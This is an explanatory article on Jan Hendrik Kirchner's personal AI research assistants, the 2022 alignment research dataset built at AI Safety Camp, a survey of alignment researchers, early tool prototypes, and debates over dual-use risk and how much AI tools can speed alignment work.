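# Jan Hendrik Kirchner's work on AI assistants for alignment research

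## Kirchner's first research assistant and the idea behind it

Jan Hendrik Kirchner is an AI alignment researcher who came to the field from neuroscience. In the early 2020s, Kirchner was a doctoral student in computational neuroscience at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt, posted on the forum LessWrong as Jan, and wrote a blog called Universal Prior, now titled *On Brains, Minds, And Their Possible Uses*. Kirchner then worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Foresight Institute's short biography, *Jan Kirchner*, Kirchner contributed to OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report and to weak-to-strong generalization, which uses smaller models to supervise more capable ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), from Anthropic, is about AI agents that do alignment research themselves.

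Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid harm. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected the field's literature into a dataset for *Understanding AI alignment research*, in which they defined the field more broadly as the study of how to ensure that AI benefits humans. EleutherAI's *Alignment* page refers to behaviour consistent with human values and goals.

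Kirchner worked with language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They can write by predicting one token after another. Training a large model from scratch takes vast amounts of text and computing power, so people who want a model for a particular purpose usually fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

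Two organisations, EleutherAI and AI Safety Camp, matter to the early work. EleutherAI is a research collective, started by volunteers in 2020, that builds language models and gives them away. Its *Year One* describes how members assembled a training dataset called the Pile and, in March 2021, released their first large models, GPT-Neo. AI Safety Camp forms teams of people who have not worked together before, helps them settle on a proposal and has them try AI safety research for a few months, according to its organisers' *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*. Kirchner joined one of these teams in 2022.

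### The case for AI help

The argument for research assistants is that if language models keep improving, they will become useful for more and more intellectual work, because companies have strong commercial reasons to make them so. The same improvement makes the alignment problem more urgent, so some of the new ability should go to alignment researchers, early enough for their progress to keep up. A research assistant is a tool that helps a human researcher search, summarise, write or think, while the human directs the work. Joe Carlsmith later made the argument more fully in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, where he wrote that working out how to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work in very little time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce.

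The argument also depends on a less certain premise, that the tools will help alignment research more than they help everybody else. A program that summarizes papers on AI safety can, with small changes, summarize papers on making AI more powerful. Kirchner's AI Safety Camp team acknowledged this dual-use risk in *A survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* and planned to tailor its tools to alignment researchers without publishing the details of its methods.

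Before Kirchner, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had posed a related question in *The Steering Problem*: given access to human-level cognitive abilities, can anyone write a program as useful as a well-motivated human who has those abilities? Much of Christiano's later work concerned a scheme in which a person trains a weak AI system, then uses it to help oversee the training of a stronger one. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the host said that Christiano had previously run OpenAI's language model alignment team and sat on the board of the non-profit Ought.

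Ought was already building a similar assistant, *Elicit*, which split a literature review into about ten smaller tasks, such as ranking papers by how likely they were to answer a question, and gave each to a language model. By early 2022, about 1,500 people used it every month. Ought's staff wanted to steer the growth of AI towards good reasoning, and they thought supervising each step of the reasoning, rather than only its outcome, would also make AI safer. Kirchner admired Elicit but wanted something more personal.

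### Building #IAN

Kirchner built his first research assistant, #IAN ("intelligence artificielle neuronale"), during a two-week vacation in 2021 and described it on Universal Prior in *Making of #IAN*. The post opens with a thought experiment from the writer Holden Karnofsky, who asks readers to imagine a copy of themselves that runs on a computer and multiplies their output. #IAN was a deliberately crude version of that idea. Kirchner found existing tools closed to the public, too narrow, or too awkward to fit into a working day. He also objected to chatbots that imitate famous explainers, because an explanation from a simulated Richard Feynman still has to be translated into one's own way of thinking. He thought he was the best person to extend his own thoughts.

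The training text was about 50 megabytes of email, messages from WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook, and notes from Roam Research, an app in which each note can link to many others. Kirchner used it to fine-tune GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that EleutherAI had recently released. Google's TPU Research Cloud, which lends researchers the company's specialised AI chips, provided the computing power. Preparing the text for training removed the links between the notes, which are most of what distinguishes a Roam collection from a set of unconnected paragraphs. A smarter way to extract the notes was first on Kirchner's list of improvements.

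Kirchner could use the finished model in three ways. From the command line, Kirchner could send it the beginning of a text and get back a continuation. A small plugin did the same inside Roam, and this was the main reason for the project. Kirchner often wanted to find a note but could not remember where it was or any keyword in it, and hoped that a model trained on the notes could recover the thought. In one demonstration, the plugin expanded a note on polarisation into a series of loosely connected ideas, including a link to the economist Tyler Cowen's "mood affiliation" that Kirchner could not remember having made. Finally, a custom Android keyboard could call the model from any text box, though Kirchner considered this "mostly a party trick".

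Little of this is about alignment. Late in the post, Kirchner writes that the aim is to build something useful rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. A footnote to the word "useful" adds, "That can help me research how to align AGI." The footnote is half-joking, and the post contains no test of whether #IAN helped with any research problem. But it does show that Kirchner already had the purpose of the 2022 tools in mind.

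### Getting usable text out of it

The quality of the output varied wildly, and much of the post is about coping with that. The simplest remedy was to run the same prompt several times and keep the best result. Kirchner supported this with a rule from Leo Gao, an EleutherAI member, whose essay *Building AGI Using Language Models* (2020) uses such cherry-picking to measure how far a model falls short. If someone has to draw N samples of L tokens each to get one of the desired quality, the model needs to improve by about log₂(N)/L bits per token to reach that quality without cherry-picking.

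The reasoning is short. If one sample in N is good enough, a model that succeeded every time would have to give such text N times as much probability. Each doubling of probability counts as one bit, so the total gain is log₂(N) bits, and dividing by L spreads it over the tokens. Choosing the best of 16 samples of 100 tokens corresponds to

log₂(16)/100 = 4/100 = 0.04 bits per token.

That is a small number, so Gao argued that cherry-picked samples show what slightly better models will do routinely. The formula also shows that each extra bit requires twice as many samples, all of which a person has to read, which limits the method. Kirchner later recalled that #IAN needed about 20 seconds to write 200 tokens, so sixteen attempts of that length, one after another, would have taken more than five minutes.

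The wording of the prompt also mattered. Direct questions usually failed. When Kirchner asked for the capital of Spain, #IAN produced more questions, including ones about the length of the human foot and the nature of a market economy. GPT-J had learned to continue text, not to answer people, and in ordinary text one quiz question often follows another. With a half-finished sentence, the answer is the natural continuation. "The capital of Spain is" first gave Seville and, on a second attempt, Madrid, followed by a wrongly named airport. Lists worked best, probably because a single prompt then returns many candidates. Given the start of a numbered list of tattoo ideas, #IAN produced sixteen, including "the second law of thermodynamics".

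Kirchner's last suggestion was to change the standard instead of the model, and accept odd output as good. He made the suggestion tongue in cheek, but sensibly limited it to matters of taste, such as drawings or song lyrics, where a strange suggestion does no harm. When he asked #IAN for a ten-year investment plan, hoping for a fund to buy, it generated a proposal to support more doctoral students and a sustainability network in Frankfurt. He did not follow the advice.

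Selecting the best samples by hand also produces a record of what the user likes, and Kirchner sketched a way to use it. The plan borrowed from Christiano's method of iterated distillation and amplification, which alternates between getting better results from a model with extra effort (amplification) and training a model to produce those results directly (distillation). Kirchner would generate several outputs in Roam, keep only the best, tag it, and after perhaps a month fine-tune a fresh model on the enriched notes. A classifier, a second model that learns to predict which outputs Kirchner would keep, might eventually do the choosing. Kirchner had not tested the plan at the time of the post and doubted that 50 megabytes would be enough for the automated version. The post also does not mention the risk that #IAN's own writing would make up a growing share of the training text with each round,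 which would reinforce any habit that the selection missed.

### Two worries

Some friends encouraged the project, while others responded, "Oh no, I already hate this". Kirchner addressed the second group's concerns. Kirchner could easily dismiss the danger of personally building something harmful, having neither the computing power nor the training in machine learning. It was harder to rule out that the post might give the idea to someone with more of both. Kirchner replied that the idea was hardly new, since people in the field had called it one of the first that anyone working on language models has. The post could at most bring it to a wider audience, and Kirchner promised to offset that by continuing to write about AI safety for the same readers.

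The other worry was that the people who had exchanged those messages with Kirchner had not agreed to become training data. Kirchner argued that if it is acceptable to write notes about conversations in a paper notepad, it should be acceptable to compute a statistical summary of them, provided that only the owner uses it. A public chatbot would not be acceptable, nor would any exchange that Kirchner did not monitor. #IAN had made plausible statements about real people but had not, so far, recounted a real event. Kirchner still acknowledged that a careful analyst might extract true details, and kept the model's weights private. The analogy holds only because the weights are private, since nobody can query a notepad from a distance. In a footnote, Kirchner admitted that some of the friends did not find these arguments soothing and said they barely addressed their reasons for saying "Oh no".

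### From a fine-tuned model to a folder of notes

#IAN helped with all the posts on Universal Prior for a while, then fell out of use. Kirchner explained why in *Making of IAN v2* (2025), published that July. The model needed a group of Google's chips running at all times, which became too expensive when the research grant ended. The notes had become a problem of their own. Adding to Roam was easy and organising the result was hard, the search function was poor, and the app slowed down as the collection grew. #IAN was supposed to solve this by absorbing the notes into its weights, but its output was more chaotic than the notes themselves. Kirchner also tried retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt, and that failed too.

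For the second version, Kirchner started with the notes, sorting the tags in the old collection by frequency and having an AI agent write a report on each of the common ones. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with tools for searching files and the web. Its instructions required it to separate observation from inference and link every observation to its source, which Kirchner thinks "mostly solves the hallucination problem", the tendency of language models to make things up. The reports went into Obsidian, an app that keeps notes as plain text files. When Kirchner spots a mistake or a gap, Kirchner adds a line about it to the daily journal. A program compares the new journal entries with the old ones, finds which reports they mention and has the model propose edits, which Kirchner accepts or rejects one by one. By Kirchner's own count, more than 95 per cent are accepted, though with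 a single reviewer this could reflect either good edits or lenient reviewing.

The assistant is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, started in the top folder of the notes with a file of instructions to act as "IAN v2". It can search years of notes, cite the passages it relies on, and edit drafts in place. Kirchner came to see the project as a small exercise in alignment with an unusually clear target. AI companies train their models towards vague notions of what people in general want, whereas IAN v2 has to suit one person, who can correct its picture of them daily. Kirchner acknowledged that this is not what "AI alignment" originally meant.

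Files have advantages over fine-tuning for storing knowledge. A fact in a file can be checked and changed in a minute, while a fact in a model's weights has no source attached and can only be corrected by more training. The files also still work when a better model comes along. Comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the files, because Claude Sonnet 4 is also far more capable than GPT-J. But the failed retrieval experiment suggests that access to the notes was not enough, and that much of the improvement came from organizing them and from the agent's ability to keep searching.

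Fine-tuning may still be better at imitating style. At its best, #IAN wrote like Kirchner's unedited notes. In a later post under the name Jan, Kirchner reported having Claude Code write a guide to Kirchner's voice. Kirchner called the results "very underwhelming", saying the model made a lot of embarrassing jokes and seemed noticeably less intelligent. For essays, Kirchner now works out the claims and their order first, then asks Claude for one paragraph at a time and rewrites each one.

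## Collecting the alignment literature into a dataset

#IAN had one person's notes to learn from. An assistant for the whole field would need the field's own writing, and in 2022 nobody had gathered it in a form that a program could read. Kirchner took on that job at the sixth AI Safety Camp with Logan Smith and Jacques Thibodeau. The three contributed equally to the resulting paper. Their co-authors were Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, then at the AI safety company Conjecture.

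Alignment researchers like to share ideas quickly, so their work is scattered. Some of it appears as papers on arXiv, a site where scientists post manuscripts before peer review. Much of it appears on the Alignment Forum, a curated offshoot of LessWrong, and the rest is in talks, half-public documents and chat messages. Kirchner and colleagues thought that this made the field hard for newcomers to enter. Earlier catalogues left out relevant sources, fell out of date, or offered no easy way to download the texts.

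### What went into it

The team counted about 6,000 texts as alignment research:

| Source | Texts | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum | 2,138 | All posts except those tagged as events |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 | Articles from 14 sites that the team considered relevant |
| arXiv papers | 707 | Existing bibliographies, papers from a newsletter and the team's own finds |
| Wikis | 582 | Entries from Arbital, LessWrong and Stampy |
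| Transcripts | 494 | Talks and interviews |
| Newsletter | 420 | Summaries from the *Alignment Newsletter* |
| Reports and other articles | 372 | Mostly documents available only as PDFs |
| Books | 23 | Full texts, available on request |

For comparison, the team also collected about 28,250 posts from LessWrong, which covers many topics besides AI, 1,679 papers that the alignment papers cite, and 1,000 papers on quantum physics. The whole collection, including some papers the team added later, came to about 89 million tokens. Measured in characters, it was roughly seven times as large as the text Kirchner had used for #IAN.

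The team selected arXiv papers strictly because it wanted as few irrelevant ones as possible, but this strictness later caused problems. It was less strict with blogs, and 278 of the 1,326 blog articles come from Qualia Computing, a site mainly about consciousness.

Talks took the most manual work. Some interviews already had transcripts online. The team ran the other recordings through otter.ai, a speech-to-text service, and paid contractors to correct the spelling and formatting. This turned hundreds of hard-to-search recordings into text.

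### Sorting the field by similarity

Next, the team wanted to know whether the texts fell into natural groups. It analysed only the Alignment Forum and arXiv, the two largest sources that did not duplicate each other, because their articles were structured regularly enough for a program to process.

The team first turned each article into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts lie close together. They used SPECTER, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that was trained using citations as a sign that papers are related. It takes a title and an abstract and produces 768 numbers. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the team used the first two to five paragraphs instead.

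A method called k-means then divided the articles into groups. The user chooses the number of groups, k, and the program places k centres among the articles. It assigns each article to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. The aim is to make this sum small:

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of article i and μ(i) is the centre of its group. More groups always allow a smaller sum, so researchers usually stop adding groups when another one would no longer reduce it much. The team stopped at five and acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective.

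The team mapped the result using UMAP, which reduces the 768 dimensions to two while trying to keep neighbouring articles together. In the comments on the team's forum post, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* (2022), at least one reader was misled by the map and asked whether grouping articles in only two dimensions might lose important information. One direction on the map seemed mostly to separate academic papers from forum posts, so groups drawn on the map might have reflected style more than subject. One of the authors replied that the grouping had used all 768 dimensions. The slight overlap between groups on the map supports this, because k-means could not have produced overlapping groups if it had worked in two dimensions.

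The program produced groups without names. The team named them after checking who had written the most articles in each and skimming some of the texts:

| Group | Articles | Subject | Mostly published on | Most prolific author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by trial and error | arXiv | Sergey Levine (55) |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Formal and conceptual groundwork | Alignment Forum | Stuart Armstrong (154) |
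| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | arXiv | Jacob Steinhardt (20) |
| AI governance | 383 | How humanity can manage the arrival of advanced AI | Alignment Forum | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) |
| Value alignment | 670 | Working out what people want and keeping AI from acting against it | Alignment Forum | Stuart Armstrong (54) |

So theory tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. The author lists are some evidence that the groups are real, because different people dominated different groups even though SPECTER was not given authors' names. The exception was Armstrong, who wrote a lot in nearly all of them.

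Kirchner and colleagues also measured how unevenly the writing was shared, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

In this formula, xᵢ is the number of articles by researcher i, n is the number of researchers, and x̄ is the mean number of articles per researcher. G is 0 if everyone writes the same number of articles and approaches 1 if one person out of many writes them all. For two researchers with one and three articles, G = 4/(2 × 4 × 2) = 0.25. Alignment foundations had the highest G of the five groups. The team took this as support for an existing complaint that foundational work is insular and depends on a few people.

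The five groups in the table add up to 3,201 articles, but the Alignment Forum and arXiv collections contain only 2,845 (2,138 + 707). Kirchner and colleagues do not explain the other 356. The date of collection is unlikely to be the reason, because the analysis used forum posts gathered on 21 March 2022, while the published dataset used a new collection from 4 June, which should have more posts. The discrepancy probably does little harm to the broad picture, but it makes the exact sizes of the groups somewhat uncertain.

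### The papers that went missing

When the team plotted articles by year, the number of Alignment Forum posts grew quickly, while the number of alignment papers on arXiv seemed to fall sharply after 2019. If real, this decline would have meant that the field was abandoning formal papers for forum posts just as AI was taking off.

The team rightly suspected that its own data explained the drop. It had started from a bibliography compiled in early 2020 and added newer papers by hand, from other lists and its own judgement. Many of those lists were also from 2020 or earlier and included few recent papers. The team also had a strict rule for adding more, so the count was bound to drop.

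To find the missing papers, the team trained a classifier to recognise alignment research. Its positive examples were the 707 alignment papers, and its negative examples were the 1,679 papers they cited. The method was logistic regression, which multiplies each of an article's 768 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

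The program learned the weights w and the constant b from 80 per cent of the papers. On the other 20 per cent, it reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75. This means that for a randomly chosen alignment paper and a randomly chosen cited paper, the classifier gives the alignment paper the higher score 75 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and a perfect classifier 100 per cent.

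Kirchner and colleagues called this good performance, but it is modest, since the classifier gets one pair in four the wrong way round. The test was hard, though, because papers that alignment researchers cite are often close to alignment research themselves. Given how strict the team had been, some were probably alignment papers that the team had missed. The classifier did better on easier material, reliably rejecting the quantum physics papers and accepting Alignment Forum posts, although it had been trained on neither.

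The team then scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those above 75 per cent. (This cutoff applies to each paper's score and is unrelated to the AUC of 0.75.) The team chose the cutoff by looking at how forum posts scored and skimming some papers. The search added 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as the hand-picked collection held, and with them included, the fall after 2019 became a steep rise.

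The repair shows convincingly that the fall was an artefact, but it is weaker evidence of how fast alignment research on arXiv grew. The team did not report what share of the 4,621 papers were about alignment, and AI research as a whole was growing rapidly in those years. If the classifier wrongly accepted a constant share of unrelated papers, the number of mistakes would also have risen every year and produced a similar curve.

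Adding the missing papers also changed the map. The team had described alignment foundations as largely disconnected from the applied groups, but some of the added papers filled the gap between foundations and agent alignment. The original five groups still occupied separate regions on the redrawn map. The team did not rerun k-means on the larger collection, and one author told a reader that doing so might change the groups slightly.

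### What published texts leave out

The team called its description of the field unbiased, but clarified in a footnote that it meant comparatively unbiased. Counting articles favours questions that are easy to write about, and gives more weight to someone who posts every week than to a researcher who spends two years on one hard proof. Some important work has no public record because the people doing it consider it dangerous to publish. Differences in format between papers and forum posts also affect the embeddings. Kirchner and colleagues pointed out that two articles in the same group may share a vocabulary without sharing a method or a research agenda.

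Even a perfect collection of finished texts would leave out most of how researchers reached their conclusions, since a ten-page paper can take years of thought. In January 2023, a Google engineer argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that this missing reasoning might be more valuable than the finished texts for training AI to do alignment research. The engineer proposed that researchers save the edit histories of their documents, record their meetings and screens, and occasionally talk through their work aloud. A model could then learn to predict the next change to a half-finished draft, rather than only the next word of a finished paper.

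Recording research for this purpose could also give alignment researchers an advantage over people working on making AI more powerful, because nobody in any science seemed to be doing it. A dataset of public posts offers less of an advantage, because any AI company can collect the same posts.

One researcher estimated that narrating his work would make it take 10 to 20 per cent longer. Constant recording is also intrusive, and a central archive of private research would be an attractive target for hackers. The engineer conceded that the recordings would matter less if models learned research mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives scores for the results, because such a model needs far fewer examples of people at work.

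### Later versions and uses

Kirchner and colleagues hoped that others would use the dataset for literature search, for fine-tuning writing assistants, and for preserving AI safety research through a global catastrophe. They built early search and summary tools themselves. By December 2022, when *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* came out, the team wanted to have a working supply of data before the next generation of models arrived.

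The first version soon went out of date because its contents stopped in June 2022. Volunteers at StampyAI, the group behind the question-and-answer site AISafety.info, took over the code and rebuilt it to fetch new articles and skip those it already had. StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset* credits the 2022 code as its basis. The version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has 14,271 documents, about half as many as the original had from LessWrong alone. StampyAI takes only selected posts from LessWrong, and Qualia Computing is no longer on its list of blogs. The dataset's description on Hugging Face warns anyone training a model that the LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom.

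The most visible use of the dataset has been in chatbots. Henri Lemoine, Thomas Lemoine and Fraser Lee, three students at McGill University, built one in 2023 in response to a $5,000 bounty and described it in *Introducing AlignmentSearch* (2023). They cut the texts into blocks of about 220 tokens, labelled each with its author and title, and computed an embedding for every block, which cost about $50. When someone asks a question, the program finds the blocks with the most similar embeddings and passes them to ChatGPT with instructions to cite them. Kirchner had tried the same retrieval method on his personal notes without success. The students thought it greatly improved ChatGPT's answers but offered no measurements, and they agreed with a commenter that the program sometimes had trouble with basic questions.

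The project's successor is the Stampy chatbot, which works in much the same way. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* warns that the chatbot still makes things up and advises readers to check the sources it links to.

Fine-tuning has produced weaker results so far. In *Reading Safety*, AyseAsude describes rerunning the collection code to get newer posts and training Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on about 13,500 documents. The model's output showed somewhat more awareness of safety issues and read more like a LessWrong post, with definitions and assumptions at the start, but the overall effect was limited. As with #IAN, training seems to have transferred style more easily than substance.

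By 2026, language models could do the job of the 2022 classifier. *The Guardrail*, a website for following AI safety research, uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to screen new arXiv papers every day. Collecting the literature still takes effort. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared AI safety with AI ethics in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. For the safety side, they extended an earlier collection of peer-reviewed papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints because so much new safety research appears outside peer-reviewed venues.

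The database project in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* also uses the dataset's code. It started from about 350 papers. Its creator gathered some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, then had Anthropic's Claude pick out and summarise the ones about AI safety. The final database has nearly 4,000 papers but few forum posts, since a search through citations mostly finds formal papers. To add posts, the creator used StampyAI's code as a "jumping off point". A commenter who works on that code recommended it over the copy of the data on Hugging Face, which was out of date.

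## Finding out what researchers need and building prototypes

Kirchner was the only user of #IAN and knew what it had to do. The AI Safety Camp team wanted to build tools for other alignment researchers, so it had to find out how those researchers worked. On 22 March 2022 the team announced an online survey and offered a call to anyone who preferred to talk. Jacques Thibodeau wrote up the results that December.

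### What 22 researchers wanted

Twenty-two people responded, though some skipped questions. About half published their research mainly on the Alignment Forum. Reading, writing, brainstorming and talking to colleagues took up most of their time, but the mix depended on the kind of work. Programmers spent by far the most time writing and debugging code. One, who studied the inner workings of neural networks, estimated that this took 70 to 75 per cent of their time. People who did conceptual research mostly read, took notes, wrote posts and thought. One spent a fifth of the time "staring into space and letting ideas bubble up" and considered this extremely important.

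Conversation took little time but was the most common source of insight. One respondent spent less than 2 per cent of their time discussing ideas and found it the most valuable activity, but didn't know enough people to do more of it. Another gets several short research prompts from a conversation, expands them in notes and then turns them into a forum post. Writing for readers exposes hidden assumptions, and somebody else may take the idea further. One person's biggest bottleneck was not knowing whether an idea was good or worth sharing, a problem that feedback helps with and reading can't solve.

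Many respondents had too much to read and struggled to find the relevant parts. One wanted to know whether somebody had already had the same idea under a different name. Programmers complained that coding up a new idea was slow, especially for someone working alone, who has to relearn each part of a program after a few weeks away from it. Theorists found it hard to come up with a suitable mathematical model for an intuitive idea, and then they still had to prove something about it.

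The team also described several possible tools and asked respondents whether each would make them more productive if it worked. Many strongly agreed that they would benefit from an AI version of their favourite alignment researcher that commented on drafts. Research summaries also appealed to them. They were less interested in a copy of the Alignment Forum where GPT would write the posts and comments, and people would vote on which to move to the real forum.

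Some respondents worried that if tools made posts easier to write, the forum might fill up with undigested thoughts, and readers might overlook good ideas from newcomers. One respondent wanted a tool that expands outlines to test whether the argument holds, instead of filling the gaps as persuasively as possible. Another hoped for a set of tools that would learn the user's interests, writing style and blind spots, which is close to what Kirchner had wanted from #IAN.

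The answers are useful for finding tool ideas but don't support reliable percentages. Even with a random sample, 11 answers out of 22 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. This sample was not random, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI tools probably like such tools more than their colleagues do. Respondents also had to assume that every tool worked, so the ratings measure what they wished for. To save time, Thibodeau had GPT-3 list the key points in the written answers, so the ranking of common themes may contain its mistakes. The many direct quotations are more reliable. Thibodeau also warned that the survey recorded how researchers worked at the time, which was probably not the best way to work.

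In 2026 another survey, *What open source tooling does AI safety research need*, asked researchers more practical questions, such as which code they keep having to write again and which experiments they cannot run for lack of a tool. People can probably answer such questions more accurately than they can rate an imaginary product.

### Three prototypes

By June 2022 the team had built three early tools on top of the dataset, which Kirchner and colleagues described briefly in their paper.

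One prototype was an interactive version of the team's map of the literature. Selecting a point displayed the article's title. A newcomer could start from a familiar paper and look at its neighbours, but the map did not show why two articles were close together.

The second was a summariser. The team fine-tuned GPT-J, the model behind #IAN, on the dataset and wrote a prompt to make it produce short summaries of articles. Fine-tuning on alignment texts familiarises a model with the field's vocabulary, but most of those texts are not summaries, so the prompt had to tell the model to summarise. In a separate post about the project, Logan Smith suggested collecting examples from Reddit, where people often end a long post with a one-line version marked "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read"). Smith also suggested putting the author's name and the score from readers' votes before each LessWrong post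 during training, so that a user could ask for text in the style of a particular author or text that would earn a high score.

The third prototype, a semantic search engine, came closest to what respondents had said they needed. It worked in four steps:

1. The user entered the address of an Alignment Forum post, and the program extracted the text.
2. SPECTER, the model the team had used for its map, turned the post into an embedding.
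3. Pinecone, a commercial database for embeddings, compared it with the embeddings of all the other articles and returned the most similar ones.
4. If the user clicked "Explain" next to a result, the program sent the abstracts of both articles to a model from OpenAI, which wrote an analysis of their similarities and differences.

Because the program compares embeddings instead of keywords, it may find an old idea under a new name. The "Explain" button could also help someone the team interviewed, who wanted to know what was new in a paper compared with others. But the model received only the abstracts, so it could not find differences that appeared only in the body of a paper.

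None of the prototypes was the simulated colleague that respondents had strongly wanted. There is no evidence that any of them saved researchers time, and Kirchner and colleagues reported no user tests. Readers who commented on *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* praised the dataset and asked about the analysis, but none mentioned using the tools. In December 2022, Thibodeau still expected to learn more "once we have prototypes people can actually play with".

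One LessWrong commenter later suggested asking anyone who thinks a tool has tripled their output whether they would rather work three hours a day with it or nine without it. The commenter doubted that many research tools would pass this test.

### Working with EleutherAI

The team invited volunteers to join #accelerating-alignment, a channel on EleutherAI's chat server. "Accelerating alignment" covered both tools that help human researchers and AI that produces alignment research itself. Kirchner later took part in a seminar with the pseudonymous researcher janus and others. They published a series of posts on language models as simulators, which can imitate many characters without being any of them. Posting as Jan, Kirchner has since written that this view is productive for models trained only to predict text but doesn't describe well what later training does to them.

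The seminar is also a rare documented case of people using language models for alignment theory. The participants used GPT to summarise their meetings and turn the summaries into posts. They also used it to generate some of the propositions and proof sketches for a post that described text generation in terms of physics. Readers had to do the checking, and they found errors. Kirchner admitted that one proposition had been wrong as stated, apologised for wasting people's time, and helped with a revised version. He didn't say whether the mistake had come from GPT or from a person.

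janus was far more enthusiastic and called GPT-3 "transformative", after months of learning to use it through an unusual method that involved steering the model closely and exploring many continuations. This was a reply to a reader who found ChatGPT about as useful for research as Google or a word processor. Both may have been right about their own experience. If a tool takes months to master, a short trial will underestimate it, although someone who has invested those months also has a reason to value the result.

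### Who else would benefit

In a post on the dual-use problem, Smith said that building the tools would do more harm than good, especially if the team gave them to everybody. Smith wanted to give them only to alignment researchers and focus on work that would be less useful to others, such as collecting alignment texts, studying how alignment researchers work and making the tools easy for them to use. The team published the alignment dataset but planned to keep most of the tools private.

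Keeping a method private may not stop others from reproducing it, because knowing that something is possible helps skilled engineers work out how to do it. Smith recalled that OpenAI had released a model that could insert text into the middle of a passage, without explaining the method, and that people Smith worked with then found a way to do it themselves.

The team was also fairly open in practice. It invited the public to its channel, and the paper explains the search engine in enough detail for a competent programmer to rebuild it. This probably did little harm, because GPT-J, SPECTER and OpenAI's models were already available to others. But their availability also suggests that the tools gave alignment researchers only a small advantage.

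A commenter on *Beliefs and disagreements about automating alignment* saw a more serious difficulty. Assistants that learn from large amounts of general text can help with writing and coding, but to produce useful new ideas about alignment, a model would have to learn much more efficiently from limited data. The commenter found that prospect "concerning". Such a model would presumably be just as useful for many other kinds of research, so the assistants that would help alignment most may also be the hardest to restrict to alignment work.

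### Would companies build the tools anyway?

Smith also considered the objection that the project was unnecessary because Ought, OpenAI, DeepMind and others had the money and the incentive to build research assistants, and were likely to build them first. Smith called this a good point, but replied that alignment researchers would still need people who could quickly fit each advance into their work, with interface code and labelled data ready. The team hoped that alignment researchers would get more than their share of the benefit in the first six months after a stronger model came out.

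Smith was right about the companies. Thibodeau noted in 2022 that some of the tools respondents had asked for, such as GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, were arriving without the team's help. Kirchner's second personal assistant also runs on a commercial product. The preparation was still partly worthwhile, since later projects such as *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* could build on the dataset's code. The six-month head start is more doubtful, because researchers in every field can start using a company's new model the day it goes on sale.

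### Do assistants help with the hard part?

One survey respondent doubted that tools for understanding large bodies of literature would help alignment much, and thought they might speed up neutral or harmful research instead. The respondent thought the field was held up because "weird/half-formed" ideas from a few people who knew what they were doing were hard to understand.

In March 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most people who wanted to build AI tools for alignment research had never worked on the hard problems of alignment and would therefore solve the wrong ones. He accepted that AI could help in the way Google does. He compared the toolmakers to a start-up that makes equipment for biologists but whose founders have never worked in a laboratory. He guessed that this inexperience would cut the founders' chance of making something really useful to about a tenth,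 even if they interviewed plenty of biologists.

Wentworth spent most of his effort finding the right definitions and measures, a part of the work that such toolmakers might miss. Coding an experiment took him hours or days, while working out which experiment would be useful took weeks or months. A program that proves theorems could show him that a definition did not let him prove what he wanted, but not how close he was to a better one.

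Survey respondents had already raised this problem when they complained about finding mathematical models for their ideas and designing experiments that would advance theory. The team's three prototypes addressed the reading problem instead. That was a sensible place to start with the language models of 2022, but it doesn't answer Wentworth's objection.

*Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* has a simple numerical version of the objection. If AI can automate the easy 70 per cent of alignment research and cannot help with the other 30 per cent, the 30 per cent remains a bottleneck. A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, gives the effect on the total time:

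speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that the tool helps with, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If a tool makes 70 per cent of the work ten times faster, the whole job is done 1/(0.3 + 0.07) ≈ 2.7 times as fast. Even if the tool did its part instantly, the speed-up could not exceed 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3. Wentworth considered a doubling plausible and a five- to tenfold gain optimistic. Thibodeau was aiming for at least tenfold, which would require tools that help with 90 per cent or more of the work.

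Still, a threefold gain would be enormous for a small field. People mainly disagree about the size of p, which depends on what they count as alignment research. The prize was meant to collect concrete tasks for them to argue about instead.

Thibodeau mostly agreed with Wentworth. He had already taken six months off from building tools to learn alignment research first-hand, and thought even that was too little. Another commenter thought Wentworth's estimate was too harsh, because general tools such as Google Scholar have helped many fields their makers were not experts in. Wentworth did not want people to give up on tools. He suggested finding ways to display what good researchers keep track of in their heads, such as the example they picture while working through mathematics. He also advised toolmakers to build for one person or a handful and improve the tool quickly. Kirchner's personal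 assistants fit that advice well, since he is both their maker and their only user.

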